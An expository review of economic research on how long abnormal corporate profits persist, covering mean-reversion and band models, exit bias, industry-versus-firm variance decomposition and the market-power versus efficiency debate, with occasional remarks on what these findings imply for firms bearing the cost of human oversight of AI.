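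The best-known American evidence is Fama and French's *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000). According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, they used an average of 2,304 firms a year from 1964 to 1995. They first estimated one rate for all firms and found that about 38 percent of the gap between a firm's profit rate and the mean closes each year. At that rate, half the gap closes in about 17 months. Like other pooled estimates, this one probably makes convergence look slower than it is.

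Fama and French then showed that profitability returns to the mean faster when it is below the mean, and also when it is further away in either direction. A gap of 10 points should therefore close by more than the single-rate estimate of 38 percent in a year, and a gap of 1 point by less.

Write-offs may explain part of both patterns, since they are often large and appear in only one year. Among the 156 American manufacturers that Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner studied, the lowest profit rates were much more extreme than the highest. The distribution became almost symmetrical once they excluded the lowest values.

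*Asymmetric mean reversion in corporate profits* used a model in which the speed of mean reversion depends on whether profits have just risen or fallen, and found two different speeds in after-tax corporate profits.

### A band with no pull

If small gaps close more slowly than large ones, the smallest may not close at all. This is the idea behind the band model that Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner fitted to 55 firms. Outside the band, profits return to the nearest edge, which is b₁ for profits below the band and b₂ for profits above it. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

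- π(t) = b₂ + λ[π(t−1) − b₂] + u(t) if π(t−1) was above b₂
- π(t) = π(t−1) + u(t) if π(t−1) was inside the band
- π(t) = b₁ + λ[π(t−1) − b₁] + u(t) if π(t−1) was below b₁

Suppose the band runs from −2 to +4 points and λ is 0.5. A firm at +10 falls to 7, 5.5 and then 4.75, as firm D did with its permanent advantage of 4 points. A firm at −10 rises to −6, −4 and then −3. A firm at +1 stays there until luck moves it, whereas firm D would climb from 1 point back toward 4.

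Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found the edges of each firm's band by trying every pair of profit rates in the firm's record, apart from the most extreme tenth, and keeping the pair that fitted best. A model this flexible will often beat a random walk by chance, so they simulated 1,000 random walks for each firm and counted how often the band fitted the simulated data as well as it fitted the real data.

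Using the band model for the firms it fitted better lowered the most common λ among the 156 firms from about 0.77 to 0.47. A straight line fitted to a firm with a band combines years with no pull and years with a strong pull, which raises the estimate of λ toward 1.

The model uses the same λ above and below the band, so it can't show whether losses fade faster. But the typical band was lopsided, with an upward pull on the bottom 30 percent of profit rates and a downward pull on only the top 20 percent.

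### Low profits that last

A firm can recover quickly from a bad year and still have low profits in the long run. The studies that sorted companies by their initial profits estimated how much of the starting gap would close in the long run. The table gives that share for the most and least profitable groups in each sample, calculated from the published averages.

| Sample | Most profitable group | Least profitable group |
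|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 602 companies, 1950–72 | 59% | 66% |
| Gschwandtner, 85 survivors | 26% | 53% |
| Gschwandtner, 72 leavers | 80% | none (gap widens by 11%) |
| Holian and Reza, 331 firms, accounting profit | about 67% | 77% |
| Holian and Reza, same firms, EVA | about 67% | 46% |

Low profits recover more than high profits decline in the three samples of surviving firms with profits taken from ordinary accounts. Holian and Reza find the reverse when they switch from ordinary accounts to economic value added (EVA) for the same 331 firms, which supports the accounting explanation.

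The pattern also reverses among the companies that left the market. With survivors and leavers combined, the most profitable third goes from 46 percent above the norm to 23 percent above it, closing half the gap. The least profitable third goes from 33 percent below to 26 percent below, closing only a fifth. More than 300 of the 500 companies eventually left, so the 72 leavers in this calculation probably get too little weight. They may not be typical, though, because Gschwandtner excluded leavers with short records or without a stable profit level.

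### How poor performers leave

Few large companies disappear through bankruptcy. Takeovers ended far more of Mueller's 1,000 companies than liquidation did. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, found the same pattern among more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About 7 percent of listed companies disappear each year, whatever their age or industry, so about half are gone within a decade.

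After a takeover, the weak business may carry on as before, but its low profits no longer appear separately from the buyer's. Mueller's 1986 book, which Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner cite, found that mergers pull companies' profitability toward the average.

These departures bias λ₋. Researchers measure how fast a loss fades using the firm's profit in the following year, so they miss every loss that ended with the firm's disappearance. Suppose ten firms are each 10 points below the norm and the true λ is 0.7. Without luck they would all be at −7 a year later, but good luck takes five to −3 and bad luck takes the other five to −11. If one of the five unlucky firms disappears before its next report, the other nine average −6.6 and λ appears to be 0.66. If three disappear, it appears to be 0.53.

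About 7 percent of firms exit each year, or somewhat more among weak firms, so this bias is probably too small to explain a large difference between λ₊ and λ₋. It matters more over several decades, as the contrast between survivors and leavers shows.

Risk-taking could add to the bias. Mueller found that persistently low profits rise and fall more with the business cycle, and suggested that low profits force firms to take risks. If a risk pays off, the firm appears to recover quickly, but if it fails, the firm may drop out of the data.

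### A firm with a permanent extra cost

A low λ₋ does not help a firm with a recurring cost, because the firm recovers from a bad year only to its own lower level of profit. The asymmetry probably also makes the costly practice less likely to last. Losses fade quickly partly because managers look for spending to cut, and they can easily find a practice such as human oversight, which consists largely of salaries. So the firm could drop the practice before rivals take much of its market.

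The strength of this pressure probably depends on the size of the gap. With the spread of profit rates that Mundt and colleagues found, the typical lower edge of the band, the 30th percentile, is roughly 3 or 4 points below the median. A cost of 2 points would leave a median firm inside the band, where nothing pushes its profits back up. A firm already 2 points below the median would end up at or beyond the edge, and its managers would have more reason to cut the cost. If the firm didn't recover, it would more likely be bought by another company than liquidated by a court, and the buyer would then decide whether to keep the practice.

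## Which firms and industries keep abnormal profits longest?

Firms that keep abnormal profits longer may also be able to bear an extra cost for longer. Economists have looked for traits that distinguish these firms, such as size or research spending, mostly to find out what weakens competition.

### The two-step method

Most studies work in two steps. Researchers first fit the standard model to each firm, which gives every firm a λ and a p. They then use these estimates as data and relate them to traits of the firm and its industry, usually averaged over the whole period. With two traits, the equation for λ would be:

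λ = a + b × size + c × concentration + error

Each firm is one observation. If b is positive, temporary profits fade more slowly at larger firms. A separate equation models p. Firms with imprecise estimates usually get less weight.

The results of the second step are noisy because the estimates it uses contain errors. With 22 pairs of years and a true λ of 0.5, the standard error of a firm's estimated λ is about 0.18. If the true values differ between firms with a standard deviation of 0.15, more than half of the variation in the estimates is noise, and even a perfect list of traits could explain only about 40 percent of that variation. Short records also shrink the estimated differences between firms, because they lower the estimate of a high λ more than that of a low one.

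Traits also change over time, while the method gives each firm a single λ. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner tested how much this matters by simulating 100 firms for 50 years, with a λ that rose by 0.5 for each unit of a trait. They repeated this 1,000 times. When each firm's trait stayed constant, the two-step estimates of the effect all lay between 0.47 and 0.53. When the trait varied from year to year, they ranged from −0.12 to 1.23, so a researcher with a single sample could get the wrong sign. This is a harsh test, because a trait that changes at random has nearly the same average at every firm, whereas real traits such as size change slowly.

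Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner therefore estimated everything in one equation, in which each year's λ depends on that year's traits:

π(t) = α(traits) + λ(traits) × π(t−1) + u(t)

This gives more precise estimates and lets a trait affect the speed of convergence and the long-run level differently. But the version with both industry and firm traits gives no firm a long-run level of its own, so lasting differences between firms probably raise its λ. In the simplest model, which has no traits, allowing for fixed differences between firms lowered λ from 0.667 to 0.538. The choice of method can also reverse a result. For the same 156 American manufacturers, faster sales growth lowered λ in the one-step estimates but raised it in the two-step estimates.

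### Differences between industries

In *Industry difference in the persistence of firm-specific returns*, Waring (1996) studied almost 13,000 American firms and found an average λ of 0.54 for 1970–89. Waring compared firms with others in the same industry and estimated how fast profits converged in each industry. The speeds ranged from almost no convergence to complete convergence within a year, so a single λ for all firms is an average of very different speeds.

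Such an average can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all industries have a λ of 0.14 and the other half have a λ of 0.94. The average of 0.54 implies that about 5 percent of a temporary profit is left after five years. But 73 percent would be left in the slow industries and almost nothing in the fast ones, or about 37 percent overall. The true range is probably narrower than Waring's estimates suggest, because the highest and lowest of many estimates are usually extreme partly by chance.

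Wiberg found differences between industries in Europe too. A test on 293 large listed firms from 14 countries, followed from 1984 to 2004, firmly rejected the hypothesis that λ is the same in every industry.

### Evidence on individual traits

The table shows which traits had a statistically significant link to λ or p at the 10 percent level. "Survivors" and "leavers" are Gschwandtner's 85 and 72 American companies, and "156 firms" refers to the one-step estimates. The three periods are separate samples of 88 to 137 American manufacturers from Gschwandtner's *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US* (2004). In a fourth sample, for 1970–90, the only link was a weak one between a larger market share and a lower p. The food makers are the 4,676 European firms that Gschwandtner and Hirsch studied.

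| Trait | Higher λ | Lower λ | Higher p | Lower p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm size | 1950–72; leavers; food makers in Belgium, France, Spain, UK | 156 firms | Leavers; 156 firms; food makers in Spain, UK | 1980–99 |
| Market share | 156 firms; food makers in Italy | – | Food makers in Spain | 156 firms; food makers in Italy, UK |
| Concentration | 156 firms; food makers in France | – | – | – |
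| Industry growth | 1960–80; survivors; food makers in France | 1980–99 | Food makers in Belgium, Italy | Food makers in Spain |
| Research spending | Waring | – | Wiberg | Food makers in Italy, UK |
| Volatility of profits | – | 1960–80; 156 firms | – | 1960–80; 1980–99; survivors; 156 firms |
| Firm growth | 1960–80; food makers in Belgium, France, Spain | 156 firms; food makers in UK | 1960–80; 156 firms; food makers in Belgium, Spain | Food makers in Italy |

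The table leaves out a longer regression for 1980–99, which added research, advertising, foreign trade and mergers. It explained about 90 percent of the variation in λ, although industry traits alone and firm traits alone each explained only about 10 percent. λ differed significantly from zero for only about a tenth of the firms, and chance would produce half that many. Most of the variation was therefore probably noise, which no trait should explain.

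Large firms often have lower costs. Gschwandtner and Hirsch cite a finding that American chicken plants twice the average size had 8 percent lower costs per unit. Large food makers can also bargain better with supermarket chains, and the cost of getting a new additive approved is small compared with their sales. Any part of human oversight whose cost does not grow with output, such as designing a review procedure, would also be small compared with a large firm's sales.

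Size may also raise λ without weakening competition, because one-off gains and losses across a large firm's many products partly cancel out, leaving slower changes more visible. In the one-step estimates, however, λ is slightly lower for larger firms, by about 0.05 for a firm with ten times the assets. Size may also matter less as firms age, since Mundt and colleagues found almost no link between size and profit among companies that had lasted 33 years. These findings don't show whether large firms' profits come from market power or efficiency.

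**Market share and diversification.** A firm with a large market share may be able to charge more or produce more cheaply, so one would expect its profits to last. But these studies measure market share poorly. They divide all of a firm's sales by the sales of its main industry, even if the firm sells much of its output in other industries. The average "market share" of the 156 firms was 62 percent, even though the four largest firms in their industries together had an average of 42 percent. In the 1980–99 sample, the median was 100 percent.

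The measure therefore partly reflects diversification, as Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner acknowledge. They argue that a diversified firm's profits settle slowly because several markets have to adjust, and note that many studies find diversified firms less profitable. That would explain why a higher market share went with a higher λ and a lower p among the 156 firms and the Italian food makers, but not why it went with a higher p in Spain.

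**Concentration.** If a few firms dominate an industry, they may find it easier to keep newcomers out and avoid price wars. But they may also keep prices low to discourage entry, or compete hard through advertising. Among the 156 firms, a 20-point rise in the combined share of the four largest producers raised λ by 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the method. Concentration had little effect in the period samples, and among the food makers its effect was significant only in France, at the 10 percent level. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2013) write in *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* that earlier research often found less persistence in concentrated industries.

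The one-step result may also be overstated. If firms in concentrated industries have larger permanent differences in profit, some of these differences would show up as a higher λ in an equation without firm-specific levels.

Fast industry growth can protect profits, because firms can sell more without cutting prices. It can also attract new firms and make it harder for established firms to avoid competing on price. The effect of growth on persistence changed from positive in 1960–80 to negative in 1980–99, and Gschwandtner suggests that competition in growing industries had become more intense. The significant results in the table all measure growth by the number of firms, which is closer to a measure of entry than of demand. If entry erodes abnormal profits, they should have faded faster where the number of firms grew quickly, but among the survivors they faded more slowly. Perhaps lasting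 profits attracted the new firms.

Research can give a firm patents and know-how that rivals cannot easily copy, but it can also help rivals overtake the firm. Waring found that profits converge more slowly in industries that spend more on research, which fits the idea that research protects leaders.

Wiberg's results concern the level of profits, although they are often read as evidence about persistence. In the main estimate, a firm that spent an extra 1 percent of its sales on research had a profit rate about 0.25 percentage points higher the next year. The equation does not allow research to change λ, so it cannot test Wiberg's conclusion that research slows convergence.

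The data are also thin, since only 4 of the 293 firms reported research spending in 1984, compared with 81 in 2004. The equation treats firms that reported none as if they did no research. The estimated effect falls to 0.18 points for spending two years earlier and to 0.14 points for spending three years earlier. Wiberg takes this as a sign that part of the link exists because high profits pay for more research.

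Research had the opposite effect among food makers, where it lowered p in Italy and the United Kingdom. Gschwandtner and Hirsch attribute this to food research mostly producing variations on existing products, and they cite estimates that 72 to 88 percent of new food products fail. In the longer regression for 1980–99, research was also associated with a lower λ. Accounting can distort these estimates by making p look too high and λ too low at firms that do research, as with firm F.

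The evidence on advertising is weaker still. Brands can keep newcomers out, but heavy advertising may also be a sign of intense rivalry. In these samples, only the longer regression for 1980–99 includes advertising, which was associated with a lower λ and a lower p.

**Capital intensity.** Expensive equipment should slow convergence in both directions, since newcomers have to buy it and struggling firms cannot easily sell it. The evidence from surviving firms supports this only slightly. Gschwandtner grouped the 85 survivors into 61 industries and found that λ was unusually high in aircraft and computer peripherals, where capital costs are high relative to labor costs. It was unusually low in seven other industries, including concrete products and pharmaceuticals. Gschwandtner says those seven have low sunk costs, which is hard to believe of pharmaceuticals. At least 37 of the 61 industries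 contained only one firm, so many of these industry effects are the λ of a single company.

**Volatility of profits.** In the American samples, firms with volatile profits earned less on average, even though investors want a higher return for taking risks. In two samples their temporary profits also faded faster. One reason may be that a single large write-off raises a firm's volatility, lowers its average profit and disappears the next year. A firm in trouble may also swing between profits and losses before it leaves the market. Volatility is calculated from the same profit figures as λ and p, so it partly describes the same behavior and explains little. Gschwandtner and Hirsch's study of European food makers is a more independent test because they measured risk by debt. Firms with more debt relative to shareholders' funds had a lower p in France and Spain, but not in the other three countries.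 A Turkish study found higher profits at firms with more volatile returns.

### Which traits predict slow convergence?

Firm size is the most consistent predictor of slow convergence. Larger firms had a higher λ in two American samples and in four of the five European countries. They had a significantly lower p in only one sample, 1980–99, and that link disappeared after controlling for industry traits. Low volatility predicts slow convergence about as consistently in the American data, but these samples come from the same database and partly overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. The coefficient on concentration is usually positive in these samples but rarely significant. The signs for market share, research, industry growth and firm growth vary across samples.

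Some of the significant results are probably due to chance. Gschwandtner and Hirsch estimated 100 effects, and 32 were significant at the 10 percent level, compared with about 10 expected by chance alone. In their data, all the traits together explained only 1 to 3 percent of the variation in λ within each country. A large firm may be somewhat more able than a small one to pay for human oversight of AI, but its size and industry statistics poorly predict how long its profits will last.

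## Does profit depend more on the industry or on the firm?

Individual firm traits such as size explain little about how long profits last. Researchers have had more success with the broader question of how much of the variation in profit is between industries and how much is between rivals in the same industry. According to Misangyi, Elms and colleagues (2006), industrial economists have looked for evidence that industries matter most, and management researchers for evidence that companies do.

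### How variance decomposition works

Both groups use variance decomposition, which divides the total variation in profit among several sources. The unit is usually a business, meaning everything one company does in one industry. Berkshire Hathaway's railway is one business and its insurance operations are another, with Berkshire as the parent of both. Vanneste (2017), in *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?*, writes the usual model as

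profit rate = m + Y + I + C + B + e

Here m is the average profit rate across all businesses and years. Y, I and C are the differences from that average associated with the year, the industry and the parent company. B is the part specific to the business that stays the same every year, and e is whatever remains.

Suppose two parents, Alpha and Beta, each own a paint business and a paper business. The table gives their profit rates in percent.

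| Business | Year 1 | Year 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Paint | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Alpha Paper | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Beta Paint | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Beta Paper | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The overall average is 10 percent. Paint averages 12 and paper 8, so the industry effects are +2 and −2. Alpha averages 11 and Beta 9, so the parent effects are +1 and −1. Year 1 averages 11 and year 2 averages 9, so the year effects are also +1 and −1. For Alpha Paint, the overall average, industry effect and parent effect add up to 13 (10 + 2 + 1). It averages 16, so its business effect is +3. In year 1 it earned 20, which is 4 points above its average. The year effect accounts for 1 of those points, and the other 3 are unexplained.

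Squaring each effect and averaging the squares over all eight figures gives the variance due to each source.

| Source | Size of the effect, in points | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Industry | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Parent | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Business | 3 | 9 | 45% |
| Unexplained | 1 or 3 | 5 | 25% |
| Total | | 20 | 100% |

Variances are in squared units, so comparing them exaggerates the gap between large and small effects. The business effect is one and a half times the industry effect in points, but its share of the variance is more than twice as large. Vanneste therefore also reports standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances.

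### Schmalensee and Rumelt

The modern debate began with Schmalensee's *Do markets differ much?* (working paper 1984, journal article 1985). It used a Federal Trade Commission survey in which large manufacturers reported their profits separately for each line of business. In the 1975 data, industry explained 19.6 percent of the variance in profits, while the parent company and market share had almost no effect.

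Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, used the same survey but found nearly the opposite, that lasting industry effects are small and lasting business effects are very large. The main difference was that Rumelt had data for four years, 1974 to 1977.

One year of data cannot separate a lasting business effect from that year's luck. In year 1 of the invented example, Alpha Paint is 9 points above the average of 11. Using that year alone, the industry would explain 2 points and the parent 2, which leaves 5. Both years of data together show that 3 of those 5 points are Alpha Paint's lasting advantage and the other 2 are luck. They also put the parent effect at only 1 point, so part of its year 1 estimate was luck too.

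Schmalensee therefore could not divide the remaining 80 percent or so of the variance. With four years of data, Rumelt could show that much of it persisted in particular businesses from year to year, and could also separate lasting industry effects from passing ones. If paint makers had an unusually good 1975, a study of that year alone would count the boom as part of the industry effect.

Over four years, a profit that fades gradually can look permanent unless the model accounts for the fading. Even if every departure from the average were temporary, a standard decomposition of four years of data would attribute about 35 percent of the variance to lasting business effects with a λ of 0.5, and about 11 percent with a λ of 0.2. With 14 years of data and a λ of 0.5, the figure would be about 13 percent. Some of the large business effect Rumelt found may therefore be luck that fades slowly.

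### McGahan and Porter

The replications that followed mostly used longer records. The review *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters* (Wang and Coff, 2022) suggests that some researchers may have hoped for a different answer, because many of them worked on corporate strategy and Rumelt had found that the parent company hardly mattered.

Anita McGahan and Michael Porter covered all the main sectors of the American economy, not just manufacturing, in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (1997). Industry explained 19 percent of the variance in profitability, the business 32 percent, the parent company 4 percent and the year 2 percent. The industry share was smaller in manufacturing and larger in sectors such as services, retail and transport, so Rumelt's manufacturing data probably understated industry's share for the economy as a whole.

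The two economists later tried to reconcile the earlier results in *What Do We Know About Variance in Accounting Profitability?* (2002). The table compares the main estimates as percentages of total variance. Vanneste collected the figures in the rows marked "analysis of variance".

| Study | Year | Industry | Parent | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalensee, 1975 | – | 19.6 | almost none | – |
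| Rumelt, 1974–77, analysis of variance | 0.1 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 41.4 |
| McGahan and Porter, 1997, main estimate | 2 | 19 | 4 | 32 |
| McGahan and Porter, 1997, analysis of variance | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 34.9 |
| McGahan and Porter, 2002, analysis of variance | 0.8 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 37.7 |

The 1997 study appears twice because its two methods gave different industry shares, 19 percent and 7 percent. The main estimate, 19 percent, came from a model that allows industry and parent effects to be correlated. The 7 percent came from an analysis of variance, which in the form used here credits one source at a time, in an order the researcher chooses. If a parent owns only drug makers and drug makers are profitable, the profit could belong to the parent or to the industry, and the method credits all of it to whichever comes first. The 1997 analysis put parents before industries. In their 2002 paper, McGahan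 and Porter concluded that both effects are important and related.

Rumelt called the parent effect negligible, even though parents seem to explain 11.6 percent of the variance in his data. If parents made no difference and each owned six businesses with unrelated profits, the average profit of the six would still vary by luck, with a sixth of the variance of a single business. Parents would then seem to explain about 17 percent of the variance. A method that subtracts the share expected from luck can reduce a figure like this to almost nothing.

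Business effects are larger than industry effects in every row of the table that separates the two, but industry effects may last longer. In *The Persistence of Shocks to Profitability*, McGahan and Porter (1999) divided changes in American companies' profits from 1981 to 1994 into industry-wide, parent-company and business-specific changes, and found that the industry-wide changes lasted longest. If, for example, industry shocks had a λ of 0.7 and business shocks a λ of 0.4, about 34 percent of an industry shock would remain after three years, compared with 6 percent of a business shock.

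This is plausible because rivals can copy a firm's new product, but competition among them does not reverse a change that affects them all, such as a new tariff. The share of variance and the speed of convergence are separate questions, so most differences in profit can lie between rivals even though a new difference between rivals fades faster than one between industries.

### Too few firms per industry

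The problem with averages of small groups affects industries as well as parent companies. If profits were pure luck, industry would seem to explain about half of the variance in profits if each industry had two firms, and about a tenth if each had ten.

Vanneste simulated profits in which industry and business effects each caused a third of the variance. With two businesses per industry, analysis of variance attributed 51 percent to industry and 19 percent to business. With 167 businesses per industry, the figures were 33 and 38 percent. A method that subtracts the amount expected from luck attributed about a third to each in nearly every case. In 25 real samples, Vanneste could predict the analysis-of-variance shares fairly well using only the number of years, industries, parents and businesses.

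The early studies were very prone to this error. Stavropoulos, Burger and Skuras report in *Data Sparseness and Variance in Accounting Profitability* (*Organizational Research Methods*, 2015) that Schmalensee and Rumelt had an average of 1.9 firms per industry. They also ran a meta-regression of 119 estimates of the industry effect from 30 studies. The average estimate was 8.9 percent, but the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.6 to 31.6 percent.

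Estimates of the industry share based on fewer than five firms per industry were 6.5 percentage points higher than those based on more than ten. The gap hardly changed when Stavropoulos and colleagues accounted for method, region, period and sector. Its standard error is 2.6 points, so the true gap could be from about 1 to 12 points. Estimates based on five to ten firms were about 2 points higher, which could be due to chance. Subtracting 6.5 points from Schmalensee's estimate would leave an industry share of about 13 percent, though this correction is rough.

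Stavropoulos and colleagues also took a large set of company accounts for 2003 to 2011 and repeated the analysis on smaller and smaller random samples. With all 289,187 French firms, narrow industries explained 1.8 percent of the variance. In a 1 percent sample, the same industries explained 5.1 percent. The share for combinations of industry and region, such as financial services in one French region, rose from 1.0 to 11.4 percent, because the average combination in the small sample contained fewer than five firms. The results for Spain were similar.

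These increases probably overstate the problem for other studies. The French and Spanish model has no term for lasting differences between firms. If an industry contains a single firm that does well for nine years, the estimated industry effect can include all nine years of that success. Models like Rumelt's include a business effect, which is meant to separate firm and industry differences. This may be why Vanneste found almost no link between sample dimensions and the industry share in the 18 samples analyzed with methods that correct for luck.

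Across those 18 samples, with 225,183 yearly observations, the average shares are 8 percent for industry, 14 percent for the parent and 36 percent for the business. Measured in standard deviations, the business effect is about twice the industry effect. Vanneste warns that the samples are not independent, since 12 of them come from the United States and most of those use the same database. Even so, the industry share seems closer to 10 percent than to the 20 percent found in the first study.

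Powell (1996), in *How much does industry matter?*, did get about 20 percent, but from the perceptions of executives. That is weaker evidence, because executives whose companies do badly may blame the industry.

### Evidence from other countries

Vanneste found similar results outside the United States. The standard deviation of business effects averaged 0.57 of the standard deviation of profit in six samples from Asia and Chile, and 0.60 in the American samples. For industry effects, the figures were 0.26 and 0.30.

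Individual countries vary much more, though small samples may explain much of that. Furman (2000) applied one method to four English-speaking countries for 1992 to 1996. The table shows the shares Vanneste took from that study.

| Country | Observations | Industry | Parent | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 690 | 19% | 10% | 49% |
| Canada | 1,142 | 30% | 9% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 6,096 | 11% | 23% | 25% |
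| United States | 12,390 | 15% | 14% | 40% |

Industry seems to matter most in the two countries with the fewest observations, as one would expect if small groups inflate the estimates. Canada is the only one of the four countries where the industry share is larger than the business share. Vanneste also tabulates a 2001 study of 14 emerging economies by Khanna and Rivkin, in which the industry share ranges from 2 percent in India, with 10,531 observations, to 27 percent in the Philippines, with 281.

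Díaz (2015), in *How much does industry and country matter in emerging economies*, studied both the size of the effects and how long they last. The study found that competitive advantages mostly belong to individual firms and last several years before fading. This is closer to the slow drift in the long American records than to the fixed business effect in the standard decomposition.

### What a large business effect means

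A large business effect means that some businesses earn more than their rivals in the same industry for as long as the data last. The decomposition is based only on which groups a business belongs to, so it cannot show whether the cause is a better product, a local monopoly or a patent.

The industry share is also a poor measure of how much industries matter. Like a norm based on the average, it misses any extra profit that all industries share. An industry's structure can also make some of its firms more profitable than others, for example when patents protect only the leader, but the decomposition counts that gap as a business effect. Broad industry codes cause the same error, because if one code covers both heart valves and bandages, the decomposition treats a difference between those two markets as a difference between firms.

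Vanneste adds that the effects are not causal. If a parent company is good at choosing profitable industries, its skill appears as an industry effect. To know what the parent contributes, we would have to see the same business under a different owner.

Some managers also appear to adjust their accounts to avoid reporting a loss. Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, point to a sharp break at zero in the distribution of profit rates among listed American companies. A company that adjusted its accounts this way every year would make its lasting profit look higher than it is.

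Mundt and colleagues argue that industry, parent and business effects disappear among companies that survive for about 25 years, and that earlier studies found these effects because their samples mixed such companies with shorter-lived ones.

A company that pays for human oversight of AI can usefully compare the cost with how much profit rates differ between rivals. Suppose profit rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is about what Mundt and colleagues found among long-lived American companies. Vanneste's averages would then imply a standard deviation of about 4.7 points for business effects and 2.3 for industry effects. An oversight cost of 2 percent of assets would be less than half the standard deviation of business effects, which are the differences between a business's profit rate and what its industry and parent company would predict. A company could easily have a larger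 advantage or disadvantage than that for other reasons, and its managers might not notice the cost in its results. But these figures don't show whether the less profitable businesses were losing customers to their rivals.

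## Do lasting profits come from market power or from efficiency?

The largest lasting differences in profit are between rivals in the same industry, and economists have long disagreed about why some rivals stay more profitable than others. One explanation is market power, the ability to charge more than cost without losing much business. The other is efficiency, meaning lower costs or a better product.

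Suppose every firm in an industry makes a unit for $90, including a normal return for its owners. Competition should keep the price near $90. If the firms collude and charge $100, each earns $10 a unit above the normal return. The price stays high only if something keeps newcomers out. Loyal buyers can also protect a single firm's profits, because the firm can raise its price and keep most of its customers.

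Now suppose the price stays at $90 and one firm learns to make the unit for $80. It also earns $10 a unit above normal, but its customers pay no more than before. Its advantage lasts only as long as rivals cannot copy the method. This firm and one of the colluding firms look the same in the standard model.

### Demsetz's test

Until the 1970s most economists favored the market power explanation. They had found that industries dominated by a few firms tend to be more profitable, and inferred that a few firms can collude more easily than many. Harold Demsetz thought efficiency might explain both the dominance and the profits. According to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, the idea began with a remark at the University of Chicago that General Motors was the only car maker earning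 any money. If high profits came from collusion, General Motors' smaller rivals should have earned them too, so perhaps it was large because it was better at making cars.

In 1973 Demsetz tested whether profits come from market power or efficiency by comparing large and small firms. If firms in concentrated industries collude, small firms there should earn more than small firms elsewhere, because a collusive price benefits every seller. If the large firms are just more efficient, only they should earn more. Demsetz found that only the large firms were more profitable in concentrated industries. Porter (1979), in *The Structure within Industries and Companies' Performance*, reports that a later study of Australian firms found the same.

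Schmalensee (1987), in *Intra-Industry Profitability Differences in U.S. Manufacturing*, put both explanations into one equation:

profit rate = a + b × market share

Here a is the profit rate of a very small firm in the industry, and b is how much the profit rate rises with market share. In Demsetz's view, a is about the same in every industry and b is large. In the older view, associated with the economist Joe Bain, a is higher in concentrated industries because collusion raises every firm's profits.

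Suppose a is 6 percent and b is 20 points in every industry. In one industry, three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, so they earn 16, 12 and 10 percent. Their average, weighted by market share, is 13.6 percent. In another industry, ten firms have 10 percent each and all earn 8 percent. The concentrated industry is much more profitable on average, even though a small firm with a given market share would earn the same in both.

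The equation leaves some market power in Demsetz's explanation. Schmalensee derives the equation from models such as Cournot competition, in which firms don't collude but each limits its output because selling more would lower the price. An efficient leader in such a market has lower costs than its rivals and also charges more than its own cost.

Demsetz's test can also miss collusion. Suppose the leaders in a concentrated industry make a unit for $80, while small firms, which lack their scale, need $95. Competition among the leaders would push the price toward $80, but they collude to keep it at $95. The small firms earn only a normal return, so the test finds no sign of collusion, even though the small firms would be out of business without it.

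Prices and costs are better evidence than profits on this question. The Fraser Institute chapter describes a 1977 study by Sam Peltzman, which found that higher concentration went with higher prices, as the market-power explanation predicts, but was much more strongly linked to lower costs.

### Porter's reply

Porter accepted Demsetz's result but attributed it to market power. In his account, an industry contains several strategic groups of firms with similar strategies. Some firms advertise a national brand, for example, while others make goods that supermarkets sell under their own labels. Mobility barriers keep firms from moving between groups. A maker of own-label soap that wanted a national brand would face much the same advertising costs as a newcomer to the industry. The leaders can therefore have market power that small firms in the same industry lack.

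Porter tested this on 38 American consumer-goods industries, using returns on shareholders' equity for 1963–65. The groups were too hard to identify, so Porter divided each industry by size. The "leaders" were the largest firms, with about 30 percent of sales or somewhat more, and the "followers" were the rest, apart from very small firms.

The correlation between the leaders' and the followers' returns was only 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. If barriers around an industry protected all its firms equally, their returns should have risen and fallen together. Leaders earned 11.68 percent on average and followers 10.84 percent, which is not a significant difference. Leaders earned far more in industries with heavy advertising or research, such as soap, soft drinks and photographic equipment. In 15 of the 38 industries, including clothing and footwear, followers earned more by at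 least half a percentage point.

These 15 industries are hard to reconcile with Demsetz's view, because firms that grew large through efficiency should not earn less than their smaller rivals. Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, however. The low correlation is weaker evidence against Demsetz than it seems, since leaders and followers that differ in efficiency need not earn similar returns.

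Porter's main objection is that less efficient firms would also like to be efficient, so something must prevent them from copying the leaders. Another economist had attributed the leaders' profits to luck in launching products, but that explanation also requires a barrier to copying. Porter's argument is good, since an advantage that anyone can copy will not last for decades.

However, the disagreement is partly about terminology. Porter counted advertising and economies of scale as barriers to entry. Glen and colleagues quote Demsetz's view that advertising, capital requirements and other supposed barriers are more often tactics of productive rivalry. A firm that spent heavily for years to build a trusted brand has both a better offer and a barrier to entry.

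### Market share, brands and productivity

In a 1986 book, Mueller found that companies with persistently high profits tend to have high market shares and to sell differentiated products, which buyers do not see as interchangeable with rival products. Mueller attributed these profits to market power. But buyers may prefer a product because of its advertising or because it is better, and a better product would also win a large market share.

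There were also exceptions. *The persistence of market power*, a chapter of that book (Mueller, 1986), lists companies with projected profits at least 50 percent above or below the average. Amalgamated Sugar was projected to settle 53 percent above it, although the company had earned 12 percent less than the average in 1950–52, its market share averaged only 2.4 percent, and sugar is hard to differentiate.

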